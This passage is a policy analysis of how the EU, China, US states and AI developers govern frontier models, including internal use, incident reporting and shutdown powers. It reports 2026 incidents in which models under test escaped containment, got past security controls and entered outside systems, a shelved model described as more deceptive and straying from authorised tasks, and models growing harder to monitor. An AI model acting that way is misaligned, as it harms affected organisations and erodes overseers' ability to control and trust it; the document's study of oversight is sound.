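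CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could improve safety if enough companies adopt it. However, the chapter involves the state early but only lightly. The company chooses its own risk levels and testing points and decides whether the results are acceptable. Officials learn enough to question that decision, but can overrule it only by using the Act's enforcement powers.

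### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Another regulation, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission must conduct evaluations and fining proceedings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

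The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. The safety questions covered protection against security threats, access for independent testers, and monitoring after release.

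By then, the Office had a harder case to deal with, because OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had also disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests. On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

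Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November it asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

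In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still gathering facts. That pace may be reasonable for a case that could end in a large fine and a court challenge, but it is very slow for stopping a model that is still in use from doing the same thing again.

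The Office also depends on companies to report incidents. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that OpenAI failed to submit a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, an online library of software packages. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

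In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers say about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing and test results. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Benifei thinks the Office already has the legal powers it needs but lacks money, expertise and political backing. More staff would help it examine what companies send, but would not reveal an incident that nobody reported.

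### Whether the Act reaches unreleased models

The largest legal dispute is over whether the Act covers models that a company has not yet released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes that the law regulates only models on the EU market. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act does not cover the summer's incidents, which all happened during tests.

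The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that the duties of systemic-risk developers apply from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. Parts of the Act support this view. The duty to assess risks expressly includes those that arise from development, and requiring notice before training would be odd if the law did not apply to the model until its sale. But a duty to notify does not by itself give the Commission power over everything a developer does next.

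The exemption also does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. A test that was supposed to stay in a closed environment does not fit that definition, even if the model escapes and affects the real world.

There may be a stronger argument if the company already sells a version of the escaped model in the EU. The Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer builds from one main training run as the same model, so the same duties could apply to test and released versions. This argument would not work for an entirely new, unreleased model. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, says there is no consensus on how the powers apply at this stage.

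Even on the Commission's reading, its strongest sanctions are weak against a model that stays inside a company, because the Commission can't withdraw a model from the European market if nobody sells it there. A fine would still hurt a company with European customers, and an order to change its safety practices might prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that regulators could require restrictions on internet access until a developer fixes its safety problems. He also warns that a company facing a market ban could say it had shut down the offending model and was using another.

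The same gap had already appeared with Mythos Preview in the spring, before the Commission had its powers. Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model, but the EU could not require it. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, access to models from August, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If a developer now kept a similar model off the European market altogether, whether it had to comply would depend on the outcome of the legal dispute.

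### China's assessment and filing

This dispute does not arise in China, where the law does not cover internal development. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) if their service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. Officials interpret this category to include most public chatbots.

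The company first applies to the provincial office of the CAC. It submits its assessment, information about its training data, lists of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the material and usually test the model themselves before passing the case to the national office. The procedure is called *bei'an*, which means putting something on record, but in practice it works much like a licence, because companies wait for a filing number before they open the service. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August, in the first group of approved services.

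A 2024 technical standard lists the 31 risks that the assessment covers, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination, breaches of trade secrets and infringements of personal rights. The company must sample at least 1,000 test questions and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a third set of legitimate questions. The 5 per cent limit discourages companies from blocking every mention of a sensitive subject.

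The Measures do not cover companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. This exempts research, internal use and services sold only abroad. It is less clear whether the Measures cover publishing a model's weights, because they regulate services and a file of weights may not be one. A developer such as DeepSeek therefore needs a filing for its public chatbot in China, but may not need one for the weights it publishes.

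The CAC had accepted 302 filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These figures count services rather than frontier models, and many belong to banks, hospitals and local companies that adapted someone else's model. A product that only connects to a model already on file can use a quicker local registration. The growth suggests the process has not stopped companies from launching products, but it is little evidence of how closely officials examine each one.

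Several changes in 2025 and 2026 extended the system without moving it to an earlier stage:

- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content.
- In November 2025, a national standard on the security of generative AI services took effect, building on the 2024 document.
- In January 2026, an amended Cybersecurity Law brought AI into that law for the first time. It supports AI research and calls for better risk monitoring, but does not require notice before training.
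- A draft rule of December 2025 on AI companions would require a security assessment when a service launches and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

The draft's second trigger would bring officials back when a service had grown large enough to affect many people. Neither the original filing nor the EU's computing threshold does that directly, although the Commission can consider the number of users when it designates a model.

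### Criticisms of the Chinese system

Critics mainly object that China's filing system is a tool of censorship. The first category of risks is political, and a company can fail the assessment because its model truthfully answers a question about Chinese history. The assessment also looks for discrimination and privacy violations, as defenders can point out, but a government could check for those without controlling political speech.

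In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, gives a more practical reason to pay attention to the system. Chinese officials have built up expertise and procedures through successive rules on algorithms, and they can reuse both for other purposes. A CAC office that already tests chatbots before launch could add tests for hacking or biological weapons without inventing a new procedure. It would need different standards, because a 10 per cent failure rate might be tolerable for offensive jokes but not for instructions for making a pathogen.

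Companies also complain of delays and unclear demands, because officials can ask for repeated changes and the law sets no firm deadline for the whole process. Small companies probably suffer most. The quicker registration helps only those that build on an approved model rather than train their own.

For AGI, the more serious gap is that the duty applies so late. A Chinese developer could train a model as capable as Mythos Preview and use it internally for months without any duty under these Measures to tell the CAC. A governance framework published under the CAC's guidance in September 2025 does discuss dangers beyond harmful content, including loss of control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is voluntary. The state may also learn about a model in other ways, such as through public investors, Communist Party committees inside companies, or state-funded computing centres.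 Beijing could learn of a model this way earlier than the EU does from a formal notice, but outsiders cannot tell how often that happens.

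## Developers' own commitments to involve governments

Chinese law does not cover a model that its developer only uses internally, and lawyers disagree about whether European law does. Developers therefore largely decide what governments learn about such models, and when. The leading companies have made promises about this since 2018, but some of the clearest have disappeared.

### OpenAI's early promises

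OpenAI published its Charter in 2018, when it was still a non-profit laboratory. It feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Case-by-case agreements would settle the details, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

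The promise in OpenAI's Charter did not involve governments. OpenAI would have decided whether a rival was close enough to AGI, and careful enough, to deserve help. The promise also assumed one clear leader. By 2026 the top American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and Amodei thought powerful AI was one or two years away. On that estimate, several rivals might have met the Charter's two-year condition at once, and the Charter offers no way to choose between them.

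OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) presented the Charter's promise to step aside for a safety-minded rival as part of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) left the promise out of its new list of OpenAI's guiding principles, and Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for such a rival. The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, so its formal status is unclear. Altman now expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Unlike the Charter's promise, this involves governments, but it includes no criteria for deciding when such a period has begun.

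OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had been more specific about what governments might do. Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that major governments could set up a project for existing efforts to join, or that developers could agree to limit how much frontier capabilities grow each year. They also expected that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to inspect and audit any AI project above a threshold of capability or computing. This agency could also restrict how the developer used the result. Companies could adopt parts of this system voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would need no licences or audits.

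But OpenAI named no threshold and did not commit to telling anyone when it reached one. The annual limit on growth resembles the "speed limits" that Amodei asked Congress for more than three years later, in November 2026.

### Three safety frameworks

The companies' more detailed promises are in their safety frameworks. Anthropic's 2025 framework contained the clearest promise to inform a government, which was to notify a relevant US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's default standard. A footnote said that if Anthropic continued training a model it had not released to the public, or gave it only a limited release, it would "likely" share details of its tests with the government instead of publishing them. Officials might therefore have learned of a dangerous model while only Anthropic's staff were using it, although the policy set no deadline for notifying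 them.

Neither provision appears in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the current version on Anthropic's website in early December. Anthropic probably removed them when it completely rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, since its later change logs do not mention them. Its staff received an early version of Mythos Preview that same day. Anthropic still told officials about the model before anyone outside the company had it, but the briefing was now voluntary. Anthropic covers its legal duties, such as those under California law, in separate documents.

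Anthropic now relies mainly on publication. It issues a Risk Report every three to six months. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. Officials can read these documents, but Anthropic may remove details that could help an attacker. A security agency might need those details, and the 2025 policy's private channel would have been a better way to get them.

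The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no comparable promise to notify a government. OpenAI publishes test results with its major releases. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says it aims to share information with the appropriate authorities if a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels" and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

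| Company | Trigger for telling outsiders | Who learns | Before or after internal use | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public | The public | After, within 30 days of the judgement | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A major release | The public | Usually after | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
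| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | A critical capability level, with a risk that safeguards do not contain | Government authorities | No set time | Google |

In all three cases the company decides whether the trigger has occurred. Google must judge both the model's abilities and its own safeguards. If it considers the safeguards adequate, it does not have to tell anyone that the model has reached a critical level. A government would probably still want to know, because it might disagree about the safeguards.

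Anthropic's 30-day deadline for publishing its analysis starts when the company concludes that a model is significantly riskier than earlier ones, which may be well after staff begin using it. If reaching that conclusion takes three weeks, the public could wait 51 days from first use for the analysis. That is longer than the roughly six weeks Mythos Preview had been in internal use when Anthropic announced it.

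### When AI research counts as automated

All three frameworks treat the automation of AI research as a danger in itself, because it could bring every other dangerous ability sooner. OpenAI's "High" level is a model that helps each researcher as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. Its "Critical" level is AI that can do the research without people, or that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI requires safeguards at the "Critical" level during development as well as before release. Google's levels are AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and AI that could do the work of any Google team trying to improve AI. Since September 2025, Google has extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of such models.

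Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, in a way that seems likely to speed progress further. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and makes training three times as efficient, a ninefold gain in all. At double the pace, a year would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

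In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI only kept progress at its usual rate. This could happen if progress would have halved without AI, perhaps because good ideas had become harder to find, but automation doubled it back. Anthropic would not count this case because the trend might continue. That makes sense if the purpose is to detect an intelligence explosion. But half of all progress would by then depend on AI, and a government might want to know that well before the pace began to rise.

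The 2025 policy also had a lower threshold, for a model able to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy no longer has the lower threshold, although a separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers part of the same danger. Anthropic accepts in the policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

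### Why Anthropic loosened its commitments

The 2025 policy also firmly committed Anthropic to pausing if a model needed stronger security than the company had in place. Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability until it had that security, and as a last resort it would delete the existing model's weights.

Anthropic now promises to delay only in certain competitive situations. One is when it has a clear lead in developing a model that crosses its automated-research threshold. Another is when every competitor at that level can make a strong case that its own models are safe. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

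Anthropic argues that the total danger depends on what every developer does. If only the careful ones pause, the least careful will determine how fast AI advances, and those that paused will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), written in a personal capacity and published the day Anthropic announced the change, defended it. Karnofsky expected the change to upset people who had thought the company was binding itself, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. The 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

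GovAI, an Oxford-based research organisation, gave a more mixed assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow in practice. GovAI welcomed the new reports, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

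Anthropic's argument supports government involvement at least as much as it supports looser promises. If competition keeps any company from pausing alone, someone has to be able to make the others pause too. Anthropic accepts this, and writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. In June 2026 it went further and asked for governments to have the power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Until governments have that power, the decision stays with companies that say competition limits what they can do.

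### Why internal use matters

Before any outsider has tested a new model, its developer can use it to write code, run experiments and train the next one. If that next model also stays inside the company and helps build a third, the public and most officials may still be judging the danger by a system two generations old. An undetected fault could also pass from one model to the next, because each helps train and test its successor.

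Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, as one step in its safety argument, that the kinds of misalignment it considers are less likely to cause a catastrophe through outside use than through internal use. Rules that start at release therefore come after the stage that Anthropic considers more dangerous in this respect. The report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude. Anthropic warns in its policy that once research is automated, AI systems may produce much of the evidence in such assessments and may be able to manipulate it, which is a good reason to have outside testers at that stage.

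A calculation with invented numbers shows how automation could affect the speed of research. Suppose AI agents could complete half of all research tasks without taking any human time. Staff would do only the other half, so research would go twice as fast. If agents could complete only a quarter of the tasks, it would go about 1.33 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.75). The real gain would probably be smaller, since people would still have to check the results and experiments would have to wait for chips. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the experiments agents can run that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

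OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A government that wanted notice before then would have at most 18 months from the announcement to decide what should trigger the notice.

According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was already happening across the industry, including at Anthropic. He meant that AI is getting better at helping to build its successors, which is a weaker claim than saying it can build them with little or no human input.

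### A shelved model and the unreleased ones

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads its safety work, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

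OpenAI used its own tests to find the problem and shelved the release, even though the market was very competitive and no law required it to. This is evidence for trusting developers with some decisions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But OpenAI both set the standard and ran the tests, and those tests may be getting less reliable. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Shelving a release also leaves open whether staff may keep using the model.

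On 24 November Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. These employees are among the few people who have seen the models in use, though their fears do not establish how dangerous the models are.

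OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Anthropic's reply addresses the harder problem, because a company that responds to danger by releasing less may also leave outsiders knowing less. Many duties begin only when a model is released. For a model kept internal, OpenAI's published test results, the EU's Model Report and China's filing would all come later or never. Stricter release standards could therefore leave governments knowing less about what companies have, unless some duty to report starts with internal use.

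Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced the delay to Anthropic's next training run. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. According to Johnson, Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The delay goes beyond anything OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it comes before the next model exists. It also shows that a company with weaker written promises can still act cautiously. But Amodei will decide whether the progress is satisfactory, just as he helps decide whether Anthropic has crossed its own thresholds.

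Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that AI companies host "embedded evaluators", independent experts with access much like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. His reason was that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The voluntary White House accord that six companies signed that month encourages similar steps and also covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms more critically as an instruction to "police yourselves". Embedded evaluators could see a dangerous model during internal use, when it matters most, but they would help a government act in time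 only if their terms of access allowed them to report to it.

Developers learn about a model before governments do and can restrict it within hours, whereas the European Commission was still gathering facts four months after the attack on Hugging Face. This is a good reason to let developers take the first protective steps, but a weaker one for letting them decide when to tell a government about the danger, since giving notice need not delay those steps. Developers can also easily change a promise to give notice. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

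Anthropic now wants rules on the speed of research as well as on the release of dangerous models. It plans to publish a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It could begin pre-training its next model the same month, before any legislature has had time to act on the framework.

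## California and other US states: from a vetoed bill to proposed limits on automated AI research

California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters, may have the first legislature to act on the speed of AI research. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, has changed his mind about how early the state should step in. In 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have imposed duties on developers before training began, but by November 2026 he was asking for stronger powers than that bill contained.

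### SB 1047 and the 2024 veto

Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to completely shut down the training run and every copy of the model the developer controlled. The attorney general and the public would have received the protocol with trade secrets removed, but nobody in government would have had to approve it before training began.

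Before using the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would have barred the developer from using or releasing the model if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would have judged the risk itself, though the attorney general could have asked a court to stop it. The bill also required yearly independent audits from 2026 and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours.

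Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that a threshold based on size could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted a law based on evidence of how AI's abilities were developing. CalMatters reported that he also argued the bill would curtail innovation.

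His point about size has held up fairly well, since developers now get more capability from less computing power. But it is a better argument for covering some smaller models than for exempting the largest ones. His point about high-risk settings looks weaker because models did harm during tests in 2026, before they were deployed.

### What SB 53 requires

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out principles without endorsing particular legislation. It favoured openness about how companies build and test their models and avoided the most divisive parts of SB 1047, including the shutdown requirement.

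Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of this advice. Newsom signed it a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must then follow that framework or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. An earlier draft also required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

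SB 53 requires the developer's framework to cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send a summary of any assessment of these risks to the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for about six weeks before announcing it, so that whole period could have fallen between two summaries.

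Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that a model could break into another company's computers without clearly triggering a report. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

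The law also forbids retaliation against employees who report serious dangers, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for doing so. It mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks, so it might not cover an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the act applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

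Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls this the first such requirement in any state. SB 1047 would have required audits to begin two years earlier.

New York's shorter deadline gives officials up to 12 more days to respond than California's. That matters if an attack is still spreading, but companies can report only what they have noticed. A prompt report may also do little to help prevent a repeat if the company has deleted the records of what its model did. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require developers to report incidents but don't say what investigation should follow or what evidence developers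 must keep.

### The test incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, models under test repeatedly entered real computer systems. The best-known case was the attack on Hugging Face. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes a lawyer as saying that hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated and got past security controls in that attack. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between late July and early September. Its developers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems.

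These incidents gave Newsom much of the evidence he had said was missing. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, which revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). He also convened four outside experts and asked them how companies and the state could make sure they were able to shut down a dangerous model. He told agencies to speed up work on two laws he had recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

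*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for allegedly failing to secure and monitor the models that attacked Hugging Face. The state did not need a new AI law to sue. A lawsuit may make companies more careful, but it starts after the harm and can take years.

### The November 2026 recommendations

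The state published its 85-page report on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set minimum safety standards for AI companies and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for containing and shutting down models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI).

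Independent checks would apply to every covered model at each stage, whether or not it showed signs of danger. A shutdown order would come much later. KQED's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) explains that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Someone would first have to notice the problem, and the company would need a chance to respond. That protects companies from hasty orders, but a model could copy itself to outside computers while officials waited for an answer. The company could then shut down only the copies it controlled.

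The cap on RSI is meant to apply before any incident, so officials would need evidence of how much research AI is doing. The governor's office describes RSI as a model designing its own successor "without human input". If that description is read literally, a company could avoid it by having one employee approve each design. A usable rule would need a measurable criterion, such as the doubled pace of progress that Anthropic uses as its own threshold, and someone outside the company to measure it.

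Experts disagree about how well the proposals define an emergency. Bureau of AI, a website on managing AI risks, objects in *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* that officials would have to judge under pressure what counts as an emergency. But it based this criticism on summaries of the proposals. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). That guidance would not bind anyone until legislators put it into law. Bureau of AI makes a stronger point when it says that a shutdown power is of little use if nobody has rehearsed the shutdown. An abrupt stop could harm hospitals or banks that rely on the model, so a rehearsal would need to include some of the model's customers.

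### The bills of December 2026

Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, the first day of the new session. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to assess and deal with severe dangers, including RSI, both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and Cal OES could order a model's training, use or release suspended in an emergency. Unlike SB 1047, AB 1 would let officials issue such an order themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill would lower the computing threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the same as the EU's.

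SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, would regulate the pace of research. Each month, developers would publish how they divide their computing among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and independent evaluators would verify the figures. Cal OES could limit the computing used for frontier research, require a minimum share for reducing risks, and delay the internal use of models that automate AI research. The state would be involved continuously, even when a company was not about to train or release a model.

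An OpenAI employee who writes as Roon worries about limits set as a share of a company's computing. Such a limit rises as the company adds chips. Suppose a developer has a million chips, uses half of them for research, and doubles its chips every year. A cap of 40 per cent cuts its research from 500,000 chips to 400,000. A year later the company has two million chips and can use 800,000 for research, more than the 500,000 it used before the cap. The cap sets its research computing back by only about four months, since log<sub>2</sub>(500,000/400,000) ≈ 0.32 years.

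The same cap would be much harsher on a company with few customers, which might use 90 per cent of its chips for research. Companies could be tempted to label research as customer service, such as training a model on customers' conversations. According to Mowshowitz, SB 27 could also allow limits on the speed of progress and even absolute limits on capability. These limits would restrain a growing company more firmly than the cap would, but officials would find capability harder to measure than chips.

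KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a third bill, SB 11, as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. It is simpler than SB 27, but legislators would have to define self-improvement precisely enough to exclude ordinary use of AI to write code, and decide what would end the ban.

Some support for the bills comes from employees of the companies they would restrict. Two OpenAI employees welcomed AB 1 and SB 27, and a Google DeepMind researcher hoped that Google would support them, though none of the three speaks for their employer. Thomas Woodside of Secure AI Project, which sponsors both bills, thinks full recursive self-improvement could begin in 2027. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He still sees that danger but thinks there is no longer time to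 avoid it.

Woodside's estimate makes a law's effective date almost as important as its contents. A bill that passes in California's regular session normally takes effect the following January, which for these bills would be 2028. A two-thirds vote of both houses can make a law take effect immediately, and a special session, which Newsom would prefer, would also be faster. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026) reports that the decision will probably fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification and shutdown authority. Newsom said on 1 December that he would order agencies to start preparing for laws that had not yet passed. Such preparation fits Winter and Bullock's advice because it shortens the wait between a decision and its enforcement.

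### Federal bills and preemption

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of President Trump's spending package, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The federal proposals of late 2026 differ on this point:

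- The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy outlined on 19 November, would require safety frameworks and incident reports. The federal government could stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". States could adopt stronger protections.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set minimum standards for state AI laws and create an Office of AI Security. It would guarantee independent verifiers access inside companies, add penalties for near misses, and widen incident reporting to cover deception by models.
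- The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would create a federal framework and block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years.

A federal law has advantages over state laws. Developers would follow one set of rules instead of several, and national agencies know more about foreign spies and rival countries' AI than any state does. For instance, California would have struggled to judge the cryptographic discoveries that companies took to the NSA. States that act alone could also slow American companies without affecting Chinese ones.

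One practical argument for state action is that Congress has not passed a comparable law. GovTech quotes the 2025 California report's view that state policies can "maintain critical pathways for federal action". The report also argued that carefully targeted rules in California could give other states a model and so reduce the patchwork of state rules that companies complain about. This has partly happened. The New York and Illinois laws share much with SB 53, but differences on deadlines and audits mean that companies still have to follow three sets of rules.

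It is also unclear how far a state's powers extend beyond its borders. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers in other states raise pigs, but the law applied to pork sold in California. An order to stop training in a Texas data center would concern a model that had not been sold anywhere. California has a stronger claim if the company's staff and managers work in the state, but a developer would probably challenge the order in court, and a judge could suspend it when it was most urgent.

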